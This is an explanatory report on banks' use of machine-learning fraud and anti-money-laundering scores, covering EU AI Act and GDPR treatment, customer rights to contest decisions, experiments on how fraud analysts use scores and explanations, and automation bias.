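A bank with limited staff can use scores to close some alerts automatically or to decide which ones analysts read first. Gerlings and Constantiou interviewed staff in 2020 and 2021 for a study of a European bank that tested both approaches on money-laundering alerts. The bank's alerts came from 70 to 100 fixed rules. A random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, then gave alerts from some of the simpler rules a score from 1 to 100.

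In the first design, the system closed the lowest-scoring alerts without showing them to analysts. This cut the analysts' workload by about 20%, but a dedicated team checked the closures, so the total reduction in work across the bank was presumably smaller. The system also left only a score for each alert it closed, whereas analysts write a comment explaining why they closed an alert. Without that explanation, staff might have to investigate the alert again if it later became relevant to a larger case.

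In the second design, coordinators used the scores to assign the most suspicious alerts first, and the system did not close any alerts itself. Analysts could see whether an alert was rated high, medium or low. One analyst admitted that seeing the rating "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". Others worried about losing time working out why a score was high. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest either explaining the score to analysts or hiding it from them. Coordinators could still use a hidden score to order the queue.

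The study did not measure how many laundering cases each design missed. Ordering the queue by score may be safer than automatic closure, but only if analysts reach the end of the queue, so that a person decides on every alert. If they run out of time, the lowest-scoring alerts go unread, as they would under automatic closure, and there may be no team checking them. In payment fraud, the threshold works much like automatic closure, since a payment that scores below it never becomes an alert.

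It is unclear how many banks use either design today. One British firm told Frontier Economics that it runs 33 AI models for fraud and combines their results to pick out payments for staff to review with customers. Of the British firms that described their changes since 2023, 20 reported new or improved monitoring systems, about 12 had increased their contact with customers, and eight had introduced payment holds or pauses. Some have set up specialist teams for "breaking the spell", their term for persuading a customer in the middle of a scam to reconsider. These counts are approximate because Frontier Economics had to classify free-text answers. They also do not cover what happens to alerts that no analyst picks up.

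## How fraud alerts differ from automated credit decisions

A customer who applies for a loan on a bank's website is asking for a decision. Software may assess her application without any staff involvement, using a credit score, which estimates how likely she is to repay. If the bank refuses, she knows, and in many countries she can ask why. A customer whose payment triggers a fraud alert has only asked the bank to move her money, and she may never learn that the payment was reviewed.

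| | Automated credit decision | Fraud alert |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The customer's application | A payment or account that scores above the threshold |
| Who sees the result | The lender and the customer | Bank staff; the customer notices at most a delay, a call or a refusal |
| Time available | Usually minutes to days | Moments to a few days, depending on the type of payment |
| Reasons | The law often requires them | Brief or none, partly to avoid helping fraudsters |
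| Right to contest | Explicit in many laws | Mostly a phone call or a general complaint |
| How errors come to light | Bad loans through missed repayments; wrong refusals mainly if the applicant objects | Missed frauds when the victim reports them; wrong refusals mainly if the customer objects |

A credit score is a forecast of whether an applicant will repay. The applicant herself cannot be certain that she will keep up her repayments for five years, and if the bank refuses her, nobody finds out whether she would have. A payment is already either fraudulent or honest when the alert appears, and the customer often knows which, as in the €4,800 case. Her objection to a fraud alert is therefore better evidence than a loan applicant's objection to a credit score. But a fraudster who controls her phone will object just as firmly, and if the bank explains its reasons in detail, he learns what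 to change next time.

### Four hard cases

Fraud detection is "non-client-facing" in the sense that only staff see the score. It may still affect the customer, as four invented cases illustrate.

After a fraud alert, a bank might hold a payment for an hour. A customer paying the deposit on a kitchen may not notice, but the delay could be expensive if the payment is the balance on a house and the seller's solicitor needs it by noon. The model's data include the amount and the payee but often not what the money is for.

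A bank might freeze a customer's account on the day her salary arrives because several people who had never paid her before have recently sent her money. She was collecting for a colleague's leaving present. Until an analyst clears the alert, she can't pay her rent or buy food. This is probably worse for her than being refused a credit card, although she would have received a formal decision only for the credit card.

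The third customer sells concert tickets, and payments from strangers have set off ten alerts in a year. Analysts correctly judged the payments legitimate each time, but the bank closes the account because its policy treats ten alerts as a sign of high risk. The same harmless habit caused all ten, so the bank is counting one piece of evidence ten times, even though its own analysts had already explained it.

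The fourth customer applies for a loan, and a fraud model wrongly marks her payslip as altered because her employer has changed its payroll software. The bank refuses the loan without saying that it suspects fraud. A fraud alert caused this credit decision, but she may spend months improving her credit record, which was not the reason for the refusal.

Under existing EU payment law, a bank that refuses a payment order must normally tell the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake, unless another law forbids it. This would help a customer whose payment the bank has rejected, but the rule wasn't written to address the ticket seller's problem.

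### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The same clause makes an exception for AI used to detect financial fraud.

A high-risk system must have a risk-management process, automatic logs and a design that allows people to oversee it. The article on oversight requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. People who suffer a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Banks that score individuals' credit must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. None of these duties apply to a fraud-detection system outside the high-risk class, although banks rely heavily on staff to oversee fraud alerts.

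The most detailed guide to the boundary is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Under the draft, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, so adding human review does not change it. A company can't make its credit-scoring model low-risk by writing into the instructions that an employee must approve each result. Human involvement can help only as evidence that the system performs a minor task, such as preparing a file for someone else to assess, which can exempt it from the high-risk class. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption. Likewise, a fraud model would not become high-risk if the bank stopped having analysts check it.

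Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the fraud exception applies only if the system's main intended use is detecting fraud. The draft's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity papers or altered bank statements in credit applications. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a narrow reading of the exception. The draft is more generous in another respect, since a fraud-detection system stays outside the high-risk class even if the bank later uses its output to assess the customer's creditworthiness.

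Payment fraud models probably don't need the exception. The Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and scoring a €4,800 transfer for fraud does not assess whether the customer can repay a debt. The exception matters mainly for fraud checks on people who apply for credit.

The European Commission excludes systems that detect money laundering from the fraud exception, on the grounds that other EU law regulates them and that laundering is not financial fraud. These systems are still not high-risk unless the bank also intends them to assess creditworthiness and links them to that task. A bank that feeds its laundering score into its lending model could therefore make the laundering system high-risk, whereas a fraud system whose score was used the same way would apparently not become high-risk.

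The customer whose payslip looked altered was refused because of a fraud tool, so the exception seems to cover her case. But the draft also treats several AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This is meant to stop companies from escaping the rules by splitting a system into parts. If the payslip check and the credit score together produce a single answer, it is unclear which passage takes precedence. DLA Piper says that financial firms already struggle to work out where one AI system ends and the next begins.

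Life and health insurers have no such exception. According to the law firm William Fry, a system that assesses risk for life or health insurance remains high-risk even if it also helps detect fraud, unless the fraud function is really a separate system with its own purpose. If an insurer's combined system wrongly flags an applicant for fraud, that applicant would therefore have more protection than a loan applicant wrongly flagged by a bank's fraud tool.

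The guidelines won't bind anyone even in their final form, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the text still appears to be a draft. There is no formal timetable for adopting it, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also gave banks more time by postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for credit scoring and the other listed uses. The duty to assess the effect on fundamental rights starts the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback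 on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

### When the score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. According to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), its Article 22 covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person significantly. Such decisions are unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that this rule applies even if the customer doesn't object.

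The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it less certain that human involvement, such as an analyst's verdict, takes a fraud case outside Article 22. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

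The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law's protection. The lender could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated, while the agency could say that it had made no decision. As Verfassungsblog points out, the court relied on the German court's description of the lenders' habits rather than investigating them itself.

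Suppose a bank's analysts almost always follow the fraud score. If the bank buys the score from an outside company, its position closely resembles that of SCHUFA's clients. If the bank built the model itself, as most of those in the ECB's workshops had, the argument about a gap is weaker, because one organisation produces the score, makes the decision and is responsible for both. The customer could still argue that the analyst's review was a formality and the decision was automated. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities support that argument, because under them human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

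Refusal rates need to be worked out separately for high and middling scores, because the overall rate can hide how closely analysts follow high scores. In the earlier example, analysts refused only 16 of the 100 payments with alerts, which is far from "almost all". But suppose ten of the alerts scored above 0.95 and the analysts refused all ten, along with six of the other 90. A score above 0.95 would then have predicted refusal every time, and a court that looked only at the overall rate would miss this.

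Even if analysts agreed with the model 100% of the time, this would not prove that they deferred to it. Analysts at one bank might phone all ten customers and hear from each that she never made the payment, while analysts at another might glance at the score and click "refuse". Both banks would have the same rate of agreement, but only the first would have made ten human decisions. The SCHUFA test concerns how heavily the decision depends on the score, which the agreement rate alone can't show, because analysts and the model may reach the same answer by separate, sound methods. It would be more useful to know what analysts decide when the score is high but the customer's evidence is good.

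When the system refuses a payment before any analyst sees it, the decision is plainly automated, and the remaining question is whether it significantly affects the customer. An hour's delay to a deposit on a new kitchen probably doesn't, but a freeze on the account that receives the customer's salary very likely does. In many cases software also places the initial hold or freeze, so an analyst who looks at the case two days later may be reviewing an automated decision that has already harmed the customer.

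A bank that lost this argument could keep using its model, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what such a law may authorise. The planned Payment Services Regulation, which calls for safeguards when banks refuse payments solely by automated means, might serve as that law. In practice, the bank would have to give customers a real way to reach a person and dispute the outcome, which is more than many customers get now.

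### Rules on human involvement elsewhere

The EU's new money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, deals with the ticket seller's situation more directly. Article 76(5) lets banks use automated processes and AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to refuse, keep or end a customer relationship. The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicion report the bank has sent to the authorities. These protections cover closures that follow from money-laundering checks. If the bank closed the account over payment fraud, the customer would have to rely on the GDPR and general banking law, even if the alerts looked the same.

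The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22. Most significant automated decisions are now lawful as long as the organisation informs the person, lets them make their case, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. A British bank that wants to avoid the safeguards must therefore show that its analysts do more than confirm the score.

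In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to send the applicant an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific even if the lender used a complicated model. The customer with the odd-looking payslip would be entitled to a notice, whatever kind of model prompted the refusal. But the rules generally exclude a refusal to authorise a purchase at the till. If the bank's fraud system declines her existing credit card in a shop, she has no right to an adverse-action notice, even though both refusals might rest on the same suspicion.

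### Review records as evidence

Disputes about whether a person really made the decision are likely to depend on what the analyst recorded. Suppose the analyst releases the €4,800 payment, it turns out to be a scam, and the customer sues. A file containing only the note "Customer confirmed payment" would do little to meet the burden of proof that the planned EU payment rules place on the bank.

A fuller note could be worse for the bank. One that reads "Customer says an adviser told her not to discuss this with us; released" is close to an admission that the warning signs were there. The lawsuit over missed warning signs at PNC presumably raises similar questions about what staff saw and when. Writing less seems a poor strategy where the bank bears the burden of proof, though banks might conclude that it is safer.

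For a claim under Article 22, the customer or a regulator would want the logs for thousands of alerts, since one file is not enough. The logs should show how long analysts spent, which evidence they opened, how often they phoned and how often they overrode a high score. An analyst who closes 400 alerts in a seven-hour shift has 63 seconds for each, which is hard to reconcile with an individual examination. A record of the evidence she opened before reaching her verdict is more reliable than an explanation she wrote afterwards, since almost any verdict can be justified in hindsight.

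Because money laundering reports are confidential, the customer will never see some records, even if she is suing over the closure of her account. She cannot find out whether the file contains a careful and convincing analysis.

### Can customers spot the errors?

The right to contest a decision is useful only if people can tell when the decision is wrong. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment for the FCA that tested whether people can do this for credit decisions. The researchers showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications each, with the applicant's details, the algorithm's decision and an explanation. Participants imagined being the applicant, accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

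Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were wrong rejections. In one, the algorithm used false data showing a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it relied entirely on past debt collection and ignored an income of £180,000. In the last, it failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000. Participants could directly check only the false data. To catch the other two errors, they had to judge whether the algorithm's reasoning made sense.

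The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm. The second showed only the features it had used and how much each mattered. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives the share of participants who challenged each wrong rejection.

| Cause of the wrong rejection | All available data | Features used | Combined | Combined, plus the rule |
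|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

People were good at catching a false fact whatever explanation they saw. They were much worse at catching bad reasoning, and they did worse when the explanation revealed more of that reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the rule may check whether the algorithm followed it but forget to ask whether the rule is sensible. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment couldn't test the mechanism.

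Of the participants who saw all the available data, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. That share was four to six percentage points higher in the other three groups, which were less accurate overall. A bank that chose its explanations by asking customers whether they found them helpful would have picked ones that led to lower accuracy.

When asked what the algorithm did, at most about half of the people in each group chose the correct answer, which was that it compared the applicant with similar people and flagged high-risk cases for manual review. Many people apparently don't realise that the process may involve an employee they could appeal to.

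The experiment is a limited guide to real disputes. Three of the five decisions were wrong, a far higher share than a working lender would tolerate, and the researchers had warned participants that errors were possible. Participants also didn't have to find a phone number or wait on hold to dispute a decision. Every group received an explanation, so the results show which explanations work better than others but not whether any works better than none. The researchers caution that their findings may be specific to this setting, and they didn't test fraud alerts.

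Still, the figures show that a bank could find many wrong rejections by reviewing only those that applicants challenge. Only about 6% of participants with the full list of data challenged the correct rejection. If 5 in 100 rejections rest on false data, the rest are right, and applicants behave as they did in the experiment, they would challenge about 4.6 of the 5 wrong rejections and 5.7 of the 95 correct ones. Around 45% of the challenges would then be justified, whereas 5% of all rejections would be wrong. Real applicants want the loan and would surely challenge more of the correct rejections, which would lower the 45%.

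Letting customers challenge decisions may help more with fraud alerts than with credit decisions, because many of the errors concern facts that the customer knows. Banks already use that knowledge when an analyst phones the customer, but not when the customer sees only "declined" and pays with another card. Fraudsters and scam victims will also challenge correct refusals, so an objection should prompt a closer look but shouldn't release the money automatically.

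### Should fraud detection have lighter rules?

Supporters of the lighter treatment can point out that a fraud check often protects the person it inconveniences. A credit refusal denies the customer something she wants, while a one-hour hold may save her €4,800. Fraudsters also adapt to the bank's defences, so heavy documentation requirements could delay the updates that customers need. And a right to a detailed explanation would extend to anyone operating the account, including a thief. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the draft guidelines, describes the high-risk category as targeted, with duties only where the risk to fundamental rights is most acute.

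Losing one's bank account seems to fit that description. The European Commission counts bank accounts and payment services among the essential private services, alongside ordinary loans and mortgages. Yet the high-risk category covers only systems that judge creditworthiness, so it includes a model that helps deny someone a modest loan but not one that helps cut her off from her salary. The drafters chose to regulate by purpose, which makes a system easy to classify before anyone uses it but doesn't account for how much harm an error can cause.

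The need for secrecy is a good reason not to publish thresholds and features, but a weaker reason not to tell a customer that the bank has frozen her account over suspected fraud and that she can bring her passport to a branch. It also doesn't justify exempting banks from duties that involve no disclosure to customers, such as keeping logs or making sure that analysts know about automation bias. The law on high-risk AI doesn't require banks to do these things for fraud alerts, though they may do them anyway under their own risk policies.

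The argument for lighter rules is strongest for brief holds on single payments, where the harm is usually small and a phone call often resolves it. The argument weakens as the restriction lasts longer, and is very weak once the bank closes an account. For decisions about whether to keep a customer, the EU's money-laundering regulation already requires human intervention and a right to challenge the decision, whatever technology the bank uses. Extending both requirements to long freezes and closures over payment fraud would not affect decisions made within ten seconds. It would take more of analysts' time, and it would protect customers only to the extent that analysts are willing and able to disagree with the score.

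## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

Very few experiments have tested how professional fraud analysts use a model's score. The two most relevant involved the same three analysts at one online retailer, not at a bank. The analysts judged past card purchases that had since turned out to be fraudulent or legitimate.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared the analysts' verdicts without the score, with the score, and with explanations of it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, first released 2022) repeated the comparison under more realistic conditions. Most of the 2021 researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had little reason to want the disappointing results they got.

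### The retailer's review band

The retailer's model gives each purchase a score from 0 to 1,000. Its system approves purchases that score below 500, declines those above 617 and sends the rest to analysts. Some of the retailer's own rules also send payments with scores outside this middle range to analysts. Between late September and late November 2019, the model scored 231,362 payments. The system automatically approved 82.1% of them and declined 3.2%, leaving 14.7%, or about 34,000 payments in eight weeks. In the earlier example of an invented bank with a million payments a day, only 0.24% of payments became alerts.

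An analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the order, the customer's device and approximate location, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may do more research or contact the customer. The first analyst therefore seems to rely mainly on the information on her screen, much of which the model has already used.

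### What the score changed

In the 2021 experiment, the three analysts first divided 200 payments among themselves and judged them using only the payment data. They then judged another 200 with the score as well, and finally 900 with the score and an explanation from one of three methods (LIME, TreeInterpreter or SHAP). All the payments came from the review band. The researchers chose them so that half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline. Accuracy in the table is the share of all payments they judged correctly.

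| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 45.7 |

With the score, analysts decided 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than a coin toss. If the score made no difference to accuracy, a drop this large would still occur by chance about 8 times in 100. That meets the 10% significance threshold Jesus and colleagues set, but not the 5% threshold most researchers use.

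The analysts also agreed with each other less when they saw the score. All three reviewed about 25 shared payments in each of the first two stages. Any two analysts gave the same verdict 77% of the time without the score and 63% with it. If they had simply been copying the score, they should have agreed more, although there is no clear verdict to copy from a middling score. Jesus and colleagues suspect that there were too few shared payments for the agreement figures to be reliable.

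Amarasinghe and colleagues used 500 payments for each version of the screen, kept the fraud rate at the 15% that analysts face in practice, and let analysts escalate cases. They added two sham explanations, one with random features and one with irrelevant features. The next table converts their results to 1,000 alerts, of which 150 are fraud and 850 are legitimate payments.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
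|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 76.6% | 73 | 159 | 59 | 79 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 74 | 102 | 22 | 51 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 58 | 90 | 32 | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 61 | 103 | 28 | 66 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 58 | 68 | 26 | 58 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 58 | 85 | 12 | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 45 | 81 | 16 | 62 |

This time the score helped analysts, who refused 57 fewer honest payments per 1,000 alerts and caught about as many frauds as before. But they still let through 76 of the 150 frauds. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every payment would have been 85% accurate, better than the analysts did with any version of the screen.

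The average times include an assumed ten minutes for each escalation. Without this, analysts took about 44 seconds per payment with data only and 38 with the score, so most of the time saving came from escalating less often. The calculations also assume that the senior analyst always decided correctly, which favours the versions with more escalations.

Analysts who saw the score said they were sure of their verdict 24% of the time, compared with 12% without the score, but their recall barely changed.

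### What explanations of the score add

Both experiments used feature-based explanations, which list the facts that raised or lowered the score. Analysts saw the six features with the largest effects, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. For the €4,800 payment, the list might show the new phone and the new payee in red and a familiar internet address in green.

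SHAP takes the difference between a payment's score and the model's average score and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is its average effect on the score over all possible orders of adding the features. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the payment, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the results. TreeInterpreter follows the payment through each decision tree and records how much the prediction changes at each branch.

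These methods often give different reasons for the same score. Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of the features they listed, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME also listed the same feature for almost 90% of payments. An analyst's idea of why a payment looks suspicious may therefore depend on which method the bank uses.

In the 2021 experiment, analysts were more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but less accurate than with data only. None of these differences was statistically significant. In the later experiment, explanations did not significantly improve on the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts down by about 16 and 14 seconds per payment.

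The later experiment tested both real and sham explanations. Some sham explanations listed features picked at random, and others listed facts that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. Analysts made about as many mistakes with the sham explanations as with the real ones, but they were surer of their verdicts with real explanations than with sham ones or with the score alone. So their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, as in the FCA's credit experiment.

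Real explanations may even have reduced recall, which was 38–41% with them and 49% with the score alone. But each version of the screen had only about 75 frauds, so a gap of ten percentage points is seven or eight payments, too few to rule out chance.

Explanations show how the model used the facts it already had but add no evidence about the payment, so their small effect isn't surprising. They could still keep an analyst from counting the new phone twice, or reveal that the model had relied on something absurd. In interviews after the experiment, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features had matched past decisions. They also wanted the screen to use the explanations to direct them to the relevant information.

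Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, had found much the same in a different setting. Their 159 participants, mostly students, judged a model's alerts about people's incomes and school grades. In the income experiment, participants were right 59% of the time before they saw a SHAP explanation and 61% afterwards, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. In the grades experiment, however, explanations drew attention to particular facts. For one pupil, 11 of 29 people mentioned absences when SHAP highlighted them, compared with 2 of 20 who saw no explanation.

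Research on AI explanations in finance still often measures which ones staff prefer. In *Designing effective explainable AI* (Maathuis, 2026), six employees who handle business loans or car-insurance fraud ranked different explanation designs. They tended to prefer short explanations, such as a few decision rules, while compliance officers and developers often wanted more detail. The rankings don't show which design leads to better decisions. The retailer experiments don't fully answer that question either, since they did not test explanations written by language models.

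### Counting errors in money

Accuracy gives every wrong verdict the same weight, whether it misses a fraud or refuses a legitimate customer, and whether the order is worth $10 or $1,000. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also calculated the revenue the retailer lost through wrong verdicts, as a share of what it would have earned with perfect ones.

They assumed that an honest customer would later spend three times the value of the current order, so that approving the order is worth four times its value. Refusing it carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later spending, an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. A missed fraud costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays fees, and risks attracting more fraud and penalties from card processors. This gives:

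share of revenue lost = (0.8 × *R* + 3 × *A*) / (4 × *H*)

Here *R* is the total value of honest payments refused, *A* the value of frauds approved, and *H* the value of all honest payments.

The published loss formula adds the cost of a missed fraud as α times the payment's value but sets α at −3, so each missed fraud would reduce the loss. If all payments were the same size, the analysts with data only would then have lost about −3% of revenue, which makes no sense. With α at +3, the result is 10.5% for data only and 9.1% with the score, close to the published 9.5% and 8.9%, so the researchers evidently did count missed fraud as a cost. The minus sign would be right if α stood for revenue, but the formula measures losses, so the sign is probably a mistake.

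The score's advantage mostly disappears under this measure, because a missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a wrong refusal of the same size and the score did not reduce missed frauds. No version of the screen did significantly better than another. The published losses ranged from 8.9% with the score alone to 11.6% with LIME.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the analysts helped. If all payments were the same size, approving everything in the review band would lose 13% of revenue and refusing everything would lose 20%, compared with about 9% for analysts who saw the score. But neither experiment tested the model deciding alone with a single threshold within the band, and the analysts' advantage over that approach might be smaller or nonexistent.

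### Why the two experiments disagree

The score lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in the 2021 experiment and raised it by almost six in the later one. The different fraud rates explain only part of this. If the analysts in 2021 had caught the same share of frauds and refused the same share of honest payments, but only 15% of the payments had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 78–80% with explanations. The data-only figure nearly matches the later experiment's 76.6%. The score would still appear to lower accuracy, but explanations would now raise it, because accuracy at a low fraud rate depends mostly on not refusing honest customers.

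Analysts showed little sign of adjusting to the high fraud rate in the 2021 experiment, where half the payments were fraudulent. With data only, they refused about 26% of payments, compared with 22% in the later experiment, where the fraud rate was less than a third as high. They may have expected about as much fraud as they usually see, which would help explain why they caught so few of the frauds.

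Chance may plausibly explain much of the rest. The 2021 experiment used only 200 payments in each of its first two stages, and its result for the score was borderline. The analysts also couldn't escalate doubtful payments, and they had less practice than when they took part again.

In both experiments, analysts always saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations. This fixed order is a weakness because practice or boredom could look like an effect of the new information. In the later experiment, they approved 72% of payments with data only, 81% with the score added, 83% with SHAP (the first explanation they saw) and more than 85% with the sham explanations, which came last. The added information may have caused the increase, or the analysts may have become more willing to approve payments over the weeks.

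The later experiment still provides better evidence because it was larger and used a realistic fraud rate. It suggests that a score can help analysts clear honest customers, but there is no sign that the score helps them find more fraud. The results also weaken the case for hiding the score, which the 2021 results had seemed to support.

### What the retailer's figures would mean for a bank

No newer published experiment seems to have measured how accurate a bank's fraud analysts are with and without a score. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) tested whether simulated users would reproduce the retailer's results. In their simulation, Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of honest payments, but the retailer's analysts refused 12% even when they had the score.

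This difference affects which payments a bank should review. In the earlier cost example, a €4,800 payment was worth reviewing if its chance of fraud was between 0.16% and 3.4%. If the bank's analysts did only as well as the retailer's did with the score, that range would narrow to 0.37% to 1.3%. The payment in the example, with a 2.3% chance of fraud, would then be cheaper to block without review.

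Bank analysts who phone customers probably do better than that, at least against unauthorised fraud.

### When the machine is wrong

Neither retailer experiment reports separately how analysts did when the score was misleading. The design would have made this hard to study, because every payment came from a narrow band of mid-range scores. Analysts therefore never saw an extreme score that was wrong, such as 900 for an honest payment.

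*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft trial that tested security staff with wrong AI verdicts, though on emails rather than payments. The 167 professionals sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. One group saw a Microsoft AI tool's verdicts and brief reasons, while a control group worked without the tool. The researchers planted one malicious email marked "safe" and one harmless email marked "malicious" in each participant's queue of 25.

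People who saw the tool's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails wrongly marked safe, compared with 17% in the control group. They misjudged 54% of the harmless emails wrongly marked malicious, close to the control group's 48%. Bono concludes that participants didn't automatically accept the tool's malicious verdicts. They do seem to have been less careful with emails it marked safe. The order of the emails may explain part of that gap, because only the group with the tool received the suspicious ones first.

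Trusting the tool was generally reasonable. The researchers had told participants that 95% of its "safe" verdicts were correct, and in each queue 19 of the 20 emails it marked safe were safe. The group with the tool judged about 17 of these 20 correctly, compared with about 13 for the control group. Following the tool made people more accurate overall but much worse at catching its one mistake. Bono recommends not having staff review emails that the tool marks safe, because their review adds little. A bank that shows its analysts a "low risk" label and relies on them to catch any fraud labelled this way could face the same problem.

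Bank employees don't always follow AI recommendations. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Germany and Italy to choose repeatedly between two applicants for a loan or a job, with recommendations from an AI (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation.

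They were nevertheless as likely to follow an AI that discriminated by gender and nationality as one that ignored both, although the researchers had told them what each AI took into account. The discriminatory AI shifted their choices against women and Italians. The task was to choose between applicants, not to detect fraud, but the results show that staff can overrule an AI often and still let its errors through. Frequent disagreement between a bank's analysts and the score therefore doesn't prove that the analysts are catching the model's mistakes.

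## Automation bias and the difficulty of spotting rare errors

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues gave people simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was usually right. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's advice although other evidence contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid raised no alarm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites this work as evidence that automation may change the kinds of errors people make without reducing the total.

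*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, combined this research with studies of complacency, in which people check too little because a system usually works. People became complacent when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. An analyst with a long queue and a customer on the phone is in a similar position.

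Alert queues add the cry-wolf effect, in which people dismiss alerts because most of them are false.

### Pressure to refuse and pressure to release

| Effect | What an analyst might do | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong output | Refuse a payment that scores 0.95 without phoning the customer | Refusing an honest payment |
| Relying on the machine's silence | Ignore an earlier payment to the same payee because it raised no alert | Missing a fraud |
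| Complacency | Stop opening the device history because the score has been right all week | Either |
| Cry-wolf effect | Release an alert quickly after twelve false ones in a row | Missing a fraud |

An analyst who trusts a high score is more likely to refuse a payment, but a run of false alerts makes her more likely to release it. Which effect is stronger should depend on the alerts she handles. If most payments scoring above 0.95 are fraud, following the score is usually right and she has little reason to question it. In a review band where only 15% of alerts are fraud, releasing payments becomes a habit. A "low risk" label strengthens that habit because her trust in the label and her experience of false alerts both favour release.

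Every case in the queue has already raised an alert, so the absence of an alert matters mainly when the analyst decides how far to look beyond the one raised. Complacency is likely to be worst when the model is almost always right and the analyst is short of time.

These predictions come from other settings, and nobody seems to have tested them together in a bank. They are consistent with the results of the online retailer's analysts, who released about half of the frauds in their review band.

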